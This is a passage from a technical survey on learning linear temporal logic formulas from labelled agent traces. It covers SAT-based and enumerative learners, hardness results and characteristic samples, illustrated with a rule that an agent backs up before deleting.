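(b ∧ ¬d) ∨ ((¬b ∧ ¬d) ∧ X(¬b ∧ ¬d)).

The formula means "begin with a backup, or do nothing in the first two steps". It has nine distinct subformulas (its syntax tree would have 17 nodes), so the search ends by n = 9. The formula overfits, since an agent that waits two steps and then deletes without a backup satisfies it.

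The search ends much earlier, but not before n = 4. A formula whose only proposition is d has the same value on {b}{d}∅^ω and ∅{d}∅^ω, because the deletion is at the same step in both. These traces have different labels, so the formula must contain b. A formula whose only proposition is b has the same value on ∅^ω and {d}∅^ω, which also have different labels, so the formula must contain d. This rules out sizes one and two.

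A formula of size three that contains both propositions must join them directly with a two-place operator. Ignoring the order of the operands of ∧ and ∨, the candidates are b ∧ d, b ∨ d, b → d, d → b, b U d and d U b. Only the two implications are true on the positive trace ∅^ω. But b → d is false on the positive trace {b}{d}∅^ω, where the agent backs up but doesn't delete in the first step, and d → b is true on the negative trace ∅{d}∅^ω, where the agent doesn't delete in the first step. So Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ are unsatisfiable.

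For n = 4, consider the operator at the root:

- It cannot be X, because {b}{d}∅^ω and ∅{d}∅^ω are identical from the second step onwards.
- It cannot be F. If F φ is true on ∅^ω, then φ is true on endless idling, and since both negative traces end that way, F φ is true on them as well.
- It cannot be G either, because any G φ that is true on {b}{d}∅^ω is also true from its second step onwards, which is the negative trace {d}∅^ω.
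- If it is ¬, its operand is one of the six formulas of size three, and none of them is true on both negative traces and false on both positive ones.

This leaves the two-place operators, which give few enough cases to check by hand. Only F d → b fits, which means "if you ever delete, begin with a backup".

Φ₄ has 88 variables for this sample: 40 for labels, 12 for children and 36 for truth values. The table gives the truth values for two of the four traces, with subformulas numbered 1 to 4.

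| Node | Subformula | {b}{d}∅^ω, t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 (loop) | ∅{d}∅^ω, t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 (loop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | d | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | F d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | F d → b | **1** | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 |

The labels fix only the two values in bold, and the constraints determine the rest. At t = 1 the whole formula is false even on the acceptable trace, because the part of the trace from that step onwards contains a deletion and doesn't begin with a backup. This doesn't contradict the label, which applies only to the trace as a whole, at t = 0.

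The formula F d → b is a correct answer to the task, but it differs from the backup rule. It rejects an agent that waits one step, backs up and then deletes. Adding that trace to the examples, labelled acceptable, would rule the formula out. The backup rule, ¬(¬b U d), also fits the four labels, but it has size five, so the program stops before reaching it.

### Further solutions and ties

After finding one formula, Neider and Gavran's program can look for further, distinct ones that fit the same sample. The usual way to do this is with a blocking clause, an extra condition that excludes the solution already found. For F d → b, numbered as in the table, the clause is

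¬x(1, b) ∨ ¬x(2, d) ∨ ¬x(3, F) ∨ ¬l(3, 2) ∨ ¬x(4, →) ∨ ¬l(4, 3) ∨ ¬r(4, 1).

The added clause requires at least one of these labels or links to be different. The solver continues on Φ₄ with this clause, so any assignment it finds describes a different graph.

Different graphs can represent the same formula. F d → b has three valid numberings, because b can come before d, between d and F d, or after F d. The solver can also choose the ignored children freely. Φ₄ has eight satisfying assignments, all of which describe F d → b. The clause above removes two of them, and two similar clauses for the other numberings remove the remaining six. Φ₄ is then unsatisfiable, which confirms that no other formula of size four fits.

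At n = 5, the solver could return F d → b again with a spare node, unless a further constraint requires every node except the root to be an operand of another node. With that constraint, the solutions include

- b ∨ ¬F d, which is equivalent to F d → b,
- ¬(¬b U d), the backup rule,
- (d ∨ X d) → b, "if you delete in the first two steps, begin with a backup".

Blocking therefore produces formulas that are written differently, but several may have the same meaning. Finding one that disagrees with the first formula on some trace requires testing each new solution for equivalence to the first, which an LTL tool can do.

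When several smallest formulas exist, the method does not favour the one the labeller had in mind. It accepts any satisfying assignment of Φₙ, and Neider and Gavran say they impose no preference among minimal consistent formulas. Which assignment the solver finds first depends on how it searches, for example on the order in which it tries variables. Another solver, or the same one given the constraints in a different order, may return a formula with a different meaning.

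The four-trace sample has only one smallest formula until the learner may also use R, which Neider and Gavran's encoding can accommodate. With R, the backup rule can be written as b R ¬d, which has size four. The formula b R (d → b) also has size four and is equivalent for an agent that takes one action at a time. Φ₄ then has three solutions with two different meanings, so the solver may return either the intended rule or F d → b, and the unchanged labels fit both equally well.

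It would therefore make sense to report all smallest formulas, or at least to check whether there is more than one. Neider and Gavran don't do this in their case study of how the computers in a distributed system, Apache Zookeeper, elect a leader. Their sample had 20 positive runs, in which the computers committed to different leaders, and 20 negative runs, in which they agreed. The sample used twelve propositions, and the algorithm returned ¬recv(2,1) U comm(1), which means that node 1 commits to a leader before it has received a message from node 2. They take this to be exactly the difference between the two groups of runs. It may well be, but they don't say whether other formulas of size four also separate the runs.

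### Other encodings of the same search

Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, use a similar search for LTLf. They represent the unknown formula as an alternating automaton, a machine whose transitions can require several continuations to succeed or allow a choice between them. Each subformula is a state. A variable RUN(e, t, s) records that the subformula at state s must be true at step t of trace e. For a positive trace, the whole formula must be true at the first step, and the constraints pass this requirement on to the operands and the next steps. For φ U ψ, either ψ must be true now, or φ must be true now and φ U ψ at the next step. This constraint is enough because a finite trace has a last step, beyond which ψ cannot be postponed.

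Negative traces are harder, since the automaton must have no successful run on them and the number of possible runs may be exponential. Camacho and McIlraith instead require a successful run for the negated formula. They obtain its constraints by negating the propositions and swapping ∧ with ∨, U with R, and X with a weak "next" that is true at the last step, so the learner never has to construct a second automaton. They also note that an all-SAT solver, which lists every satisfying assignment, could extract all consistent formulas up to a given size.

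Neider and Roy call this encoding almost identical to the original, but the differences in operators and in how size is counted can change the answer. Camacho and McIlraith apply negation only to propositions, count ¬d as a single unit, and allow R. Under their definition, b R ¬d has size three, while F d → b becomes b ∨ G ¬d and has size four. If we cut the example's four traces to three steps each, the only smallest consistent formula under this definition is b R ¬d, the backup rule itself. Neider and Gavran's definition gives F d → b for the same behaviour and labels. Camacho and McIlraith's definition gives the better result here because it happens to suit this rule, and Neider and Gavran's could do better on another.

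Riener, in *Exact Synthesis of LTL Properties from Traces* (2019), divides the search by the shape of the syntax graph. The program first generates unlabelled directed acyclic graphs, called partial DAGs. For each shape, a solver then chooses only the propositions and operators. F d → b, for example, belongs to the shape in which the root has two children and one of them has a child of its own. The problems for different shapes are independent, so several processors can work on them at once, and the method still returns a formula of minimum size. Riener reports that it runs about 20 times faster than the best earlier method.

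Other learners keep the encoding's division into structure and truth values but use a different kind of solver. *SYSLITE* learns formulas about the past with a program-synthesis solver. According to Neider and Roy, it represents truth values as bit vectors, so one operation can handle a whole row of a table like the one above. *Towards ILP-based LTLf passive learning* uses answer set programming. The user writes the rules of LTLf and the labels as a logic program, and a solver finds the formulas that satisfy them.

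## How the search scales and what it recovers on synthetic traces

The SAT search always ends, but it can take far too long, partly because the encoding grows with the cube of the trace length and partly because the problem itself is hard for any method. Bordais, Neider and Roy prove in *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas* that it is NP-complete to decide, given a sample and a number B, whether some formula of size at most B is consistent with the sample. A program can check a proposed formula in polynomial time by evaluating it on every trace, but a polynomial-time method for deciding whether such a formula exists would prove P = NP.

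### Why the problem is hard

Most of their hardness proofs start from the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. Its input is a collection of sets and a number k, and the question is whether some k elements include at least one from every set. For the sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4} and {1, 4}, no single element is enough, but 1 and 4 together are.

A simplified version of their reduction works for any learner that may use ∨. Each element j gets a proposition aⱼ. Each set becomes a positive trace that repeats a single step forever, so the example gives {a₁, a₂, a₃}^ω, {a₂, a₄}^ω and {a₁, a₄}^ω. The only negative trace is ∅^ω, and B is 2k − 1.

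If k elements hit every set, joining their propositions with "or" gives a consistent formula of size at most 2k − 1. In the example, this formula is a₁ ∨ a₄, which has size three. Conversely, a formula of size 2k − 1 can mention at most k propositions, because joining k propositions takes k − 1 binary operators. To be consistent, it must also mention a proposition from every set, since otherwise it would have the same value on that set's positive trace as on ∅^ω. The propositions it mentions therefore form a hitting set.

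Nothing in these traces changes over time. The difficulty is choosing which propositions to mention. A learner faces the same choice when an agent has dozens of tools, each with its own proposition.

Restricting the operators rarely makes learning easier. Bordais and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard whenever the learner may use a two-place operator, logical or temporal, any number of times. It becomes easy if the two-place operators are all logical and their number has a fixed limit. Chains of one-place operators then collapse, because F F φ means the same as F φ, F G F φ means the same as G F φ, and every X can move to the front. This leaves few enough formulas to try them all. The backup rule is outside this class because it needs U or R.

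In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) study finite traces in which each step carries exactly one letter of an alphabet. They find that learning a formula from such traces is NP-complete for almost every selection of operators from F, G, X, ∧ and ∨. The exceptions are very weak languages, such as those without ∧ and ∨, or those with only ∧ and ∨. Learning formulas built from F and ∧ is already hard with three letters, and learning formulas built from X and ∧ is hard even with a single positive trace. They leave open whether learning full LTL, which includes U, is also hard when the alphabet is fixed.

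Even a nearly smallest formula can be hard to find. For formulas built from X and ∧, Mascle and colleagues give a fast greedy algorithm that finds a formula at most about log n times as large as the smallest, where n is the number of negative traces. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP.

These results concern the size of the formula more than the amount of data. Mascle and colleagues describe a naive algorithm that tries every formula up to size k. Its running time is exponential in k but linear in the number and length of the traces. A rule as short as the backup rule should therefore be learnable even from a large sample, if the program can test each candidate quickly.

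### The 2018 experiments

Neider and Gavran tested their SAT search on 192 artificial samples. They took common specification patterns, such as G ¬p₀ and F p₁ → (¬p₀ U p₁), and drew random lasso traces with |u| + |v| = 10. A trace was positive if it satisfied the pattern and negative otherwise. They also added one proposition that the pattern does not mention, for the learner to ignore.

Sample size, measured as the total length of the traces, ranged from 50 to 5,000, or about 5 to 500 traces. The search frequently timed out on samples larger than 2,000, or about 200 traces.

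A second algorithm, meant for larger samples, uses the SAT search only on small subsets. It picks a few positive and a few negative traces, learns a smallest formula that separates them, and repeats this until every pair of a positive and a negative trace is separated by at least one formula. It then learns a decision tree that classifies the whole sample correctly, using the formulas' truth values on each trace as features. The tree is equivalent to a combination of the small formulas with "and", "or" and "not".

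With subsets of three positive and three negative traces, this algorithm finished all 192 samples, taking 21 seconds on average. Its formulas averaged 1.41 times the size of those from the SAT search. About 70% were the same size, but some were four times as large.

### Did the learner recover the pattern?

Neider and Gavran noticed that one of the small formulas was often the pattern behind the sample, and took this to suggest that small subsets already characterise the samples completely. Their figures support part of this. With subsets of ten positive and ten negative traces, the trees averaged 1.2 decision nodes, so for most samples a single formula learned from at most 20 traces fitted all the labels. But a formula that fits all the labels need not be the pattern behind the sample, and they don't report how often it was.

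The search will probably miss at least one pattern, F p₁ → (¬p₀ U p₁). This pattern has size six, while ¬p₀ U p₁ has size four and agrees with it on every trace that contains p₁. If p₁ is true at each of the ten positions with probability one half, only about one trace in 1,024 lacks it, so a sample of 200 traces has about an 82% chance of containing no such trace. In that case the smaller formula fits every label, and the SAT search cannot return the pattern. Fahim and colleagues' method also returned the smaller formula in place of this pattern.

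Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, report that drawing traces at random often gives samples that formulas much smaller than the target formula can separate. Most later benchmarks instead translate the target formula into an automaton and sample accepting and rejecting runs from it.

The set-up helped in the cases where the 2018 learner recovered the pattern. The patterns were short and there were few propositions, so there were few other small formulas the learner could return instead. Random traces also vary a lot, so they quickly rule out many wrong formulas.

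The backup rule shows how much this variety matters. The formula F d → b, which the SAT search returned for the four-trace sample, gives a different result from the rule when the agent idles first, then backs up, and later deletes something. If an agent backs up, deletes or idles with equal probability at each of ten steps, about 16% of its traces have this form, so a sample of 20 would include at least one about 97% of the time.

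Real agents don't act at random. If an agent always starts tasks that involve deleting by making a backup, a thousand of its rollouts may contain no trace of this kind. Recovery on random traces is therefore weak evidence that a learner will find the intended rule from an agent's logs.

### Scarlet

The number of formulas grows about sevenfold with each additional node in the syntax tree. Raha and colleagues give estimates of roughly 270,000 formulas of size 8 and 86 billion of size 15. Their tool, Scarlet, searches only part of this space. It works on finite traces, leaves out U and R, and first generates "directed formulas", which list events in a fixed order. For example, F(b ∧ F X d) means that the agent backs up at some point and deletes something later.

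Scarlet builds longer directed formulas from shorter ones. For each formula and trace, it stores the positions where the formula's last event can occur, so to add another event it checks only what comes after those positions. It also generates the dual formulas, which use G and ∨, by swapping the positive and negative traces and negating the result.

If no single formula fits the sample, Scarlet combines several with ∧ and ∨. It gives each formula the score

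(number of traces classified correctly) / (√size + 1)

and tries joining the five best formulas with the others. Raha and colleagues call the problem of finding such a combination Boolean set cover. Once Scarlet has a consistent formula, it can report it and keep looking for a smaller one, so a run that reaches its time limit may still give a usable answer. They report that it constructs formulas an order of magnitude larger than earlier methods could.

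Because Scarlet leaves out U and R, it cannot express some rules about order. For example, no formula without these operators expresses the backup rule on traces of every length. For any such formula, there are two traces it cannot distinguish, even though the first action is a backup in one and a deletion in the other. In both traces, backups and deletions alternate, with long idle stretches before the first action and between actions. Scarlet can still fit a finite sample generated by the backup rule, for instance with b ∨ G ¬d on the four-trace sample, but it cannot return the rule itself.

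### Enumeration on graphics processors

Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024) returned to trying every formula in order of size, but on a graphics processor, which performs many simple operations at once. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* describes their method. For each formula, the program stores one row of bits per trace, with a 1 at every step where the formula is true. On the finite trace {b}{d}∅, the row for b is 100 and the row for d is 010. Shifting the row for d one place to the left gives 100, the row for X d. Other operators can also be computed with only a few operations on whole rows, so testing a new formula takes very little computation.

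If two formulas have the same rows for all traces in a sample, they are observationally equivalent on that sample, and the program keeps only one of them. This doesn't affect the size of the smallest solution, because any formula built from the discarded one has a counterpart built from the one the program kept.

But observationally equivalent formulas can mean different things. In the four-trace sample, the only backup is in the first step of a trace, so b and F b have the same rows. The program keeps b and drops F b, so it never builds F d → F b ("if you ever delete, back up at some point"), which also fits the labels. This kind of learner is therefore unsuited to listing all the formulas that fit a sample.

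When the search becomes too large, the method splits either the positive or the negative traces in half and solves each half separately. It joins the two formulas with ∨ if it split the positive traces and with ∧ if it split the negative ones. The combined formula is consistent with the whole sample but may be larger than necessary.

### Boolean set cover

*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) combines both ideas in a tool called Bolt, which runs on an ordinary processor. Bolt first enumerates all formulas up to size 8, counted as nodes of the syntax tree, and keeps only one from each group of observationally equivalent formulas. If none of them fits, Bolt combines them using only ∧ and ∨, without adding temporal operators.

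From then on, only the truth value at the first step of each trace matters, so Bolt can replace each row of bits with a single bit. Many more formulas then become indistinguishable, which reduced the number of distinct formulas by a factor of 3.5 on average across 780 test tasks. Bolt also drops many formulas when it finds another that is no larger and gets at least the same traces right. It uses beam search, keeping the 100 most accurate combinations of each size and building larger ones from them. If this fails too, it splits the sample as the graphics-processor method does.

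The benchmark has 15,595 tasks, each with a 60-second time limit. The traces are 16, 32 or 64 steps long. A typical task has 5, 20 or 100 positive traces and may have a different number of negative ones. The table shows how many tasks each tool solved overall and in four of the ten task families.

| Tasks | Total | Scarlet | Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 |
| Common patterns, as in the 2018 experiments | 81 | 74 | 81 |
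| Ordered sequences, a₀ U (a₁ U (a₂ …)) | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
| Subsets, F a₀ ∧ F a₁ ∧ F a₂ … | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
| One positive trace, and negative traces that differ from it in a few bits | 500 | 3 | 304 |

Bolt was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70% of the tasks, and its formulas were as small or smaller on 98%. It solved the common patterns in a few milliseconds on average, so the patterns used in 2018 are no longer a serious test of speed. The ordered sequences favour Bolt because Scarlet lacks the U (until) operator. Bolt still failed on almost 40% of the last family, which matters most for safety rules because a labeller may well be comparing runs that differ in one action.

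On the 11,038 tasks where the two could be compared, the graphics-processor method solved 10,948 and Bolt solved 10,259. The comparison leaves out 4,557 tasks because the graphics-processor implementation cannot handle traces of 64 steps or more. All these results measure running time and formula size, not whether the learned formula agrees with the original one on new traces.

### When the answer may not be the smallest

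The SAT search and plain enumeration both guarantee a smallest formula. Bolt guarantees one only if it finds the formula in its first phase, which covers sizes up to 8. The backup rule, ¬(¬b U d), is within that limit because it has five nodes. Scarlet, beam search, the decision-tree variant and splitting the sample do not guarantee a smallest formula.

The faster methods weaken the claim that the learned formula is the simplest explanation of the labels. A SAT search proves that no smaller formula with the chosen operators fits the labels, whereas a faster method may have missed one. Bolt's formulas were on average only 1% larger than the smallest that any tested tool found, but even smaller ones may exist.

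A formula that is larger than necessary can also mislead its reader. If a program splits the positive traces at random and returns φ₁ ∨ φ₂, the result looks like a rule that permits two kinds of behaviour, but the two parts may reflect only which traces landed in which half.

A SAT solver can sometimes restore the guarantee of minimal size afterwards. If a fast tool returns a formula with m distinct subformulas, showing that Φₘ₋₁ is unsatisfiable rules out every smaller size, because Φₙ allows unused nodes. This holds only if the encoding uses the same operators and the same kind of traces as the tool. On large samples the check may time out, and the user then knows only that the formula fits the labels.

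## What a finite set of labelled traces can and cannot determine

A SAT search can prove that no formula smaller than the one it returns fits the labels, but the intended rule may be a different formula that also fits them. In full LTL, for every finite sample, some formulas that are not equivalent to the intended rule also fit the labels. A learner that prefers small formulas can still find the intended rule from a finite sample if the sample includes certain traces.

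### Every finite sample leaves rivals

Let φ be any formula consistent with a finite sample, and let w = uv^ω be any lasso trace outside the sample. Some formula χ is true on w and on no other trace. To build it, we describe the first |u| + |v| steps of w completely and add, for every proposition p,

X^|u| G(p ↔ X^|v| p),

where X^k stands for k X's in a row and ↔ for "exactly when". The description fixes u and the first pass through the loop, and the added condition makes the loop repeat forever. Now consider

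ψ = (φ ∧ ¬χ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ χ),

which means "φ or χ but not both". On every sampled trace χ is false, so ψ has the same truth value as φ and fits every label. On w, χ is true, so ψ and φ disagree. Therefore ψ is a rival of φ.

In the four-trace sample from the worked example, if φ is the backup rule and w is ∅∅{d}∅^ω, then ψ is the backup rule except that an agent that idles for two steps, deletes something and then idles forever doesn't need a backup. A shorter χ often works, because it only has to be false on the sampled traces. Here X X d, "the agent deletes in the third step", is enough. With this χ, ψ disagrees with the backup rule on every trace with a deletion in the third step, so it accepts ∅∅{d}∅^ω and rejects {b}∅{d}∅^ω, but it still fits all four labels.

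The proof works for any trace outside the sample. When the class of formulas is full LTL, the version space, which is the set of all formulas in the class that are consistent with the sample, contains both formulas that accept such a trace and formulas that reject it. More labels don't change this for the remaining unlabelled traces, since each label settles only its own trace. Any prediction about a new trace therefore depends on how the learner chooses among the consistent formulas.

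### Safety rules have rivals too

One might hope that safety properties are easier to pin down, because a finite prefix is enough to show a violation. But restricting the learner to safety properties still leaves rivals. Suppose the intended rule is G ¬d, "the agent never deletes", and let Sₙ mean "the agent deletes nothing in the first n steps":

Sₙ = ¬d ∧ X(¬d ∧ X(¬d ∧ …)), with ¬d occurring n times.

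Each Sₙ is a safety property, because any violation happens within n steps. It is true on every positive trace, since those traces contain no deletions. Every negative trace uv^ω contains a deletion within its first |u| + |v| steps. If n is at least the largest |u| + |v| in the sample, Sₙ is therefore false on every negative trace and fits all the labels. Yet it allows ∅ⁿ{d}∅^ω, in which the agent deletes after n idle steps.

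The backup rule has similar rivals, which forbid a deletion before a backup only during the first n steps. Each rival is more permissive than the intended rule, and a monitor that enforced it would stop checking after step n. Longer traces raise n but do not rule out such rivals.

### How a preference for small formulas can settle the matter

Sₙ has size 2n, whereas G ¬d has size three. A learner that returns a smallest consistent formula therefore never returns Sₙ in this form for any n above one. A finite sample is enough for such a learner.

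Suppose the intended rule is expressible, and let s be the size of the smallest formula that expresses it. With finitely many propositions and operators, only finitely many formulas have size s or less. By Büchi's theorem, which Farzan and colleagues cite, each of these that is not equivalent to the rule disagrees with it on some lasso trace. Choosing one such trace for each non-equivalent formula, and labelling it according to the rule, gives a finite set T.

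Suppose a correctly labelled sample contains T. A formula of size s fits the sample, so the learner returns a formula of size at most s. Any formula within that size that is not equivalent to the intended rule misclassifies a trace in T, so the returned formula must be equivalent to the intended rule.

Once the sample contains T, the smallest formulas that fit it are all equivalent, so it doesn't matter which one the solver finds first. Further correct labels can't change the result. If all labels are correct and every lasso trace eventually appears, the learner therefore reaches the intended rule after finitely many labels.

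T can be very small, because one trace may refute many formulas. For G ¬d, three traces are enough if the learner uses b, d and the eight operators of Neider and Gavran:

- ∅^ω, labelled acceptable,
- {d}∅^ω, labelled unacceptable,
- ∅{d}∅^ω, labelled unacceptable.

To check this, we only need to consider formulas of size three or less. Formulas that mention only b have the same value on all three traces, because b is never true in them. Formulas that mention both b and d must join them directly with a two-place operator, and none of these fits the labels. Formulas that mention only d and are true on ∅^ω, but are not equivalent to G ¬d, are also true on at least one of the two negative traces. For example, ¬d is true on ∅{d}∅^ω, and X ¬d is true on {d}∅^ω. The formula S₂, "no deletion in the first two steps", fits all three labels, but it has size four.

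### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the learner's propositions and operators can express the intended rule. LTL has no formula for "the agent backs up in every second step, whatever it does in between". If the labeller judges by such a rule and the sample keeps growing, every formula the learner returns eventually misclassifies a trace. There are only finitely many formulas of each size, so the learned formulas must grow without limit. If a learned formula keeps getting larger as correct labels arrive, the learner may therefore lack an operator or a proposition.

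The labels must also be correct. If one is wrong, an exact learner cannot recover the intended rule, however many correct labels follow.

The assumption that the sample contains T is the hardest to check, because T depends on the rule that the user is trying to find. The three labels above are also correct under the backup rule. If the labeller has that rule in mind, a smallest-formula learner still returns G ¬d from the same three traces, with the same proof that no smaller formula fits. Adding {b}{d}∅^ω, labelled acceptable, would rule out G ¬d, but nothing in the original sample indicates that such a trace is missing, so the learner can return the intended rule without anyone being able to tell that it has.

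Checking for other smallest formulas that fit the sample helps only partly. If the program finds an inequivalent one, the sample is too small to distinguish between them. If it finds none, the learned formula is the only smallest one that fits, up to equivalence, but the intended rule may still be a larger formula. Searching through larger formulas soon takes a lot of computation.

### Fewer operators or richer traces

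A set of labelled traces uniquely characterises a formula within a class if the formula fits the traces and every other formula in the class that fits them is equivalent to it. Any learner that returns a consistent formula from the class will then return that formula or an equivalent one, whether or not it prefers small formulas. Full LTL has no unique characterisations, but smaller classes may. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) studies which sets of operators guarantee a unique characterisation for every formula, and how the answer depends on the kind of trace. The paper also uses a strict form of F, written F̂, which means "at some step after the present one".

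| Kind of trace | Operators that guarantee a unique characterisation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | any subset of six particular sets, listed below | G ¬d, written with F and ¬: ∅ accepted, ∅{d}∅ rejected |
| Infinite | X, ∧, ∨, true, false | b ∧ X b, with b as the only proposition: {b}{b}∅^ω accepted, ∅{b}^ω and {b}∅{b}^ω rejected |
| Transfinite | F, F̂, ∧, ∨, true, false | F(p ∧ q ∧ F(r ∧ F(p ∧ q))), discussed below |
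| Schematic, standing for many finite traces | F, F̂, ∧, ∨, true, false | F(p ∧ q): one accepted pattern and one rejected pattern |

For finite traces and at least two propositions, ten Cate and colleagues classify every selection from U, F, F̂, X, ∧, ∨, ¬, true and false that has at least one temporal operator. A selection guarantees unique characterisations exactly when it is part of one of these six sets:

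- F̂, X, ∧, true
- F, ∨, true, false
- F, ¬, true, false
- F, F̂, X, true
- X, ¬
- F̂, ¬

None of them contains U, so none can express the backup rule. Each also lacks ∧ or ∨.

The first set works for much the same reason as the earlier proof, except that a labelled trace limits the size of the formulas, rather than the learner's preference for small ones. If a formula has n nested temporal operators, its characterisation can include a positive trace of n + 1 steps in which every proposition is always true. A formula built from F̂, X, ∧ and true can be true on this trace only if it has at most n nested temporal operators. This leaves only finitely many inequivalent formulas, and adding one trace to distinguish the original formula from each of the others completes the characterisation.

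With F and ∧ this is no longer possible. Consider F(p ∧ q), where p and q are propositions that can be true together, and compare it with the chain

F(p ∧ F(q ∧ F(p ∧ …))).

If p and q are true together at some step, that step satisfies every link of the chain. If they are never true together, each link between p and q needs a later step, so a long enough chain is false on any given finite trace. So for every finite sample, some chain fits the labels as well as F(p ∧ q) does.

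This example comes from *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (Fortin, Konev and colleagues, 2022), which also shows how a limit on formula size removes the problem. If the learner considers only path-shaped formulas up to size n, built with X, F and ∧, two positive traces and one negative trace are enough for a unique characterisation. The negative trace repeats {p}{q} n times, so it is long enough to satisfy every chain of the permitted size. A user who knows a limit on the size of the intended rule can therefore get a unique characterisation even when none exists without that limit.

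A single infinite trace, ({p}{q})^ω, can rule out chains of every length when labelled negative, because every chain is true on it and F(p ∧ q) is false. According to ten Cate and colleagues, this trace and the positive trace ∅{p,q}∅^ω characterise F(p ∧ q) among all formulas built from F, ∧, ∨, true and false. This is slightly wrong, because q ∨ F(p ∧ q) also fits both labels. Adding ({q}{p})^ω as a negative trace corrects the error.

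The characterisations with X, ∧ and ∨ work because these formulas contain no negation, so making more propositions true can never turn one from true to false. In the table's example, every trace that satisfies b ∧ X b has a backup at every step where {b}{b}∅^ω does. Every trace that violates the formula lacks a backup at the first or second step, so one of the two negative traces has a backup at every step where the violating trace does. The three labels therefore determine the verdict on all other traces.

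Infinite traces are not enough for every formula built from F and ∧. The formula in the table requires p and q together, then r, then p and q together again, where r may also share a step with either pair. A rival replaces the first "p and q together" with a long alternation of p and q. Ten Cate and colleagues refute every such rival at once with a transfinite trace, which continues after infinitely many steps:

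({p,r}{q,r})^ω · {p,q}^ω · ({p,r}{q,r})^ω

The first part contains alternations of every length, each followed by r and, in the second part, by p and q together. After the second part, p and q are never true together again, so the original formula is false. Similarly, ∅^ω{d}, in which the agent idles forever and then deletes something, separates G ¬d from every Sₙ.

Ten Cate and colleagues adapt transfinite traces, which no agent can produce and no labeller could watch, into schematic examples that people could use. A schematic example is a pattern that stands for many finite traces. It is positive if every trace of that form is acceptable and negative if none is. Replacing "forever" with "any number of times", written \*, turns a transfinite trace into a pattern. For F(p ∧ q), the positive pattern is "anything, then a step with p and q, then anything", and the negative pattern is any sequence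 of steps in which p and q are never true together.

Schematic examples also characterise the backup rule on finite traces, although the rule lies outside the class in the table. If "any" stands for an arbitrary step, the labeller can accept ∅\* and ∅\*{b}any\* and reject ∅\*{d}any\*. Together, these patterns cover every finite trace of an agent that takes one action at a time, so only the backup rule fits them. But the labeller has to judge infinitely many runs at once, and someone who can confidently reject "any run whose first action is a deletion" has more or less stated the rule. Ten Cate and colleagues believe that schematic examples cannot characterise every LTL formula over finite traces, but they haven't proved it.

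The guarantee fails once negation is allowed, even for transfinite traces. Suppose the intended formula is just b, and the learner may use only F, ∧ and ¬. In each negative trace, b changes between true and false some number of times. Choose a k different from all of these numbers. The formula "b is true in the first step, or b changes exactly k times" fits every label, because it is true whenever b is and false on all the negative traces. It is also true on some traces where b is false. Adding X to F, ∧ and ∨ removes the guarantee too, even without negation. Most rules for agents forbid something, and many also specify an order, so these restrictions exclude much of what a user would want to learn.

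### Samples for one particular learner

The set T is a characteristic sample, meaning a finite sample from which a particular learner returns the target and keeps returning it as correct labels are added. It is not a unique characterisation, because larger rival formulas also fit it. Ten Cate and colleagues use a technique that Gold introduced in 1967 to prove that every LTL formula over finite traces has a characteristic sample for a suitable learner. Gold's criterion is that after some finite time the learner's guesses are all the same and correct, according to the abstract reproduced by the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography.

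In Gold's technique, the learner and a teacher agree on a list of all formulas, and the learner returns the first one that fits the sample. To teach the tenth formula, the teacher takes each of the first nine that differs from it in meaning and adds a trace that distinguishes the two. Later formulas don't matter because the learner never reaches them. If the list is ordered from small to large, the learner returns a smallest formula that fits the sample and breaks ties by list order. The set T also rules out formulas of the same size as the target that differ from it in meaning, so it works however the learner breaks ties.

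No learner can do without distinguishing traces. Suppose two inequivalent formulas each have a characteristic sample for the same learner, and the formulas agree on every trace in both samples. Both formulas then fit the combined sample, so by the definition of a characteristic sample, the learner would have to return each of them from it, which is impossible. At least one of the two samples must contain a trace on which the formulas disagree.

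Characteristic samples can be large, and Gold's technique may need exponentially many traces. Ten Cate and colleagues cite a result by Barzdin and Freivalds that polynomially many can be enough, though it doesn't limit their length. They use automata to bound the total length. An LTL formula of size n has an equivalent Büchi automaton with 2^O(n) states. If we write each lasso trace uv^ω as the finite word consisting of u, a separator and v, the words for the accepted traces form a regular language. If the Büchi automaton has N states, a deterministic finite automaton with at most 2^N + 3^(N²) states can recognise this language. Such an automaton has a characteristic sample whose size is polynomial in its number of states, so the total length is at most doubly exponential in n.

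Going through deterministic automata cannot give a substantially better bound. Ten Cate and colleagues describe a family of formulas whose size grows linearly in n but whose automata need at least 2^(2^n) states. Each formula requires the n-bit word after a marker to have appeared earlier in the trace. When the automaton reaches the marker, its state must record which of the 2^n possible words have appeared, and there are 2^(2^n) possible sets of such words. For n = 5, this is more than four billion. This is a worst case for one method, and a method that doesn't use automata might need far less. When the rule is short, a characteristic sample can be as small as the three traces for G ¬d.

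### How many randomly drawn traces are enough

In practice, users take whatever runs the agent produces rather than choosing traces to rule out particular formulas. The guarantee from learning theory is then weaker, namely that the learned formula will rarely disagree with the intended rule on further runs of the same kind.

Let H be a finite class of formulas that the user fixes before seeing the sample, and let |H| be the number of formulas in it. Suppose each trace in the sample is drawn independently from the same probability distribution and labelled correctly. The error of a formula is the probability that it disagrees with the intended rule on a new trace from that distribution. If the number of traces m satisfies

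m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every formula in H that fits the sample has an error of at most ε.

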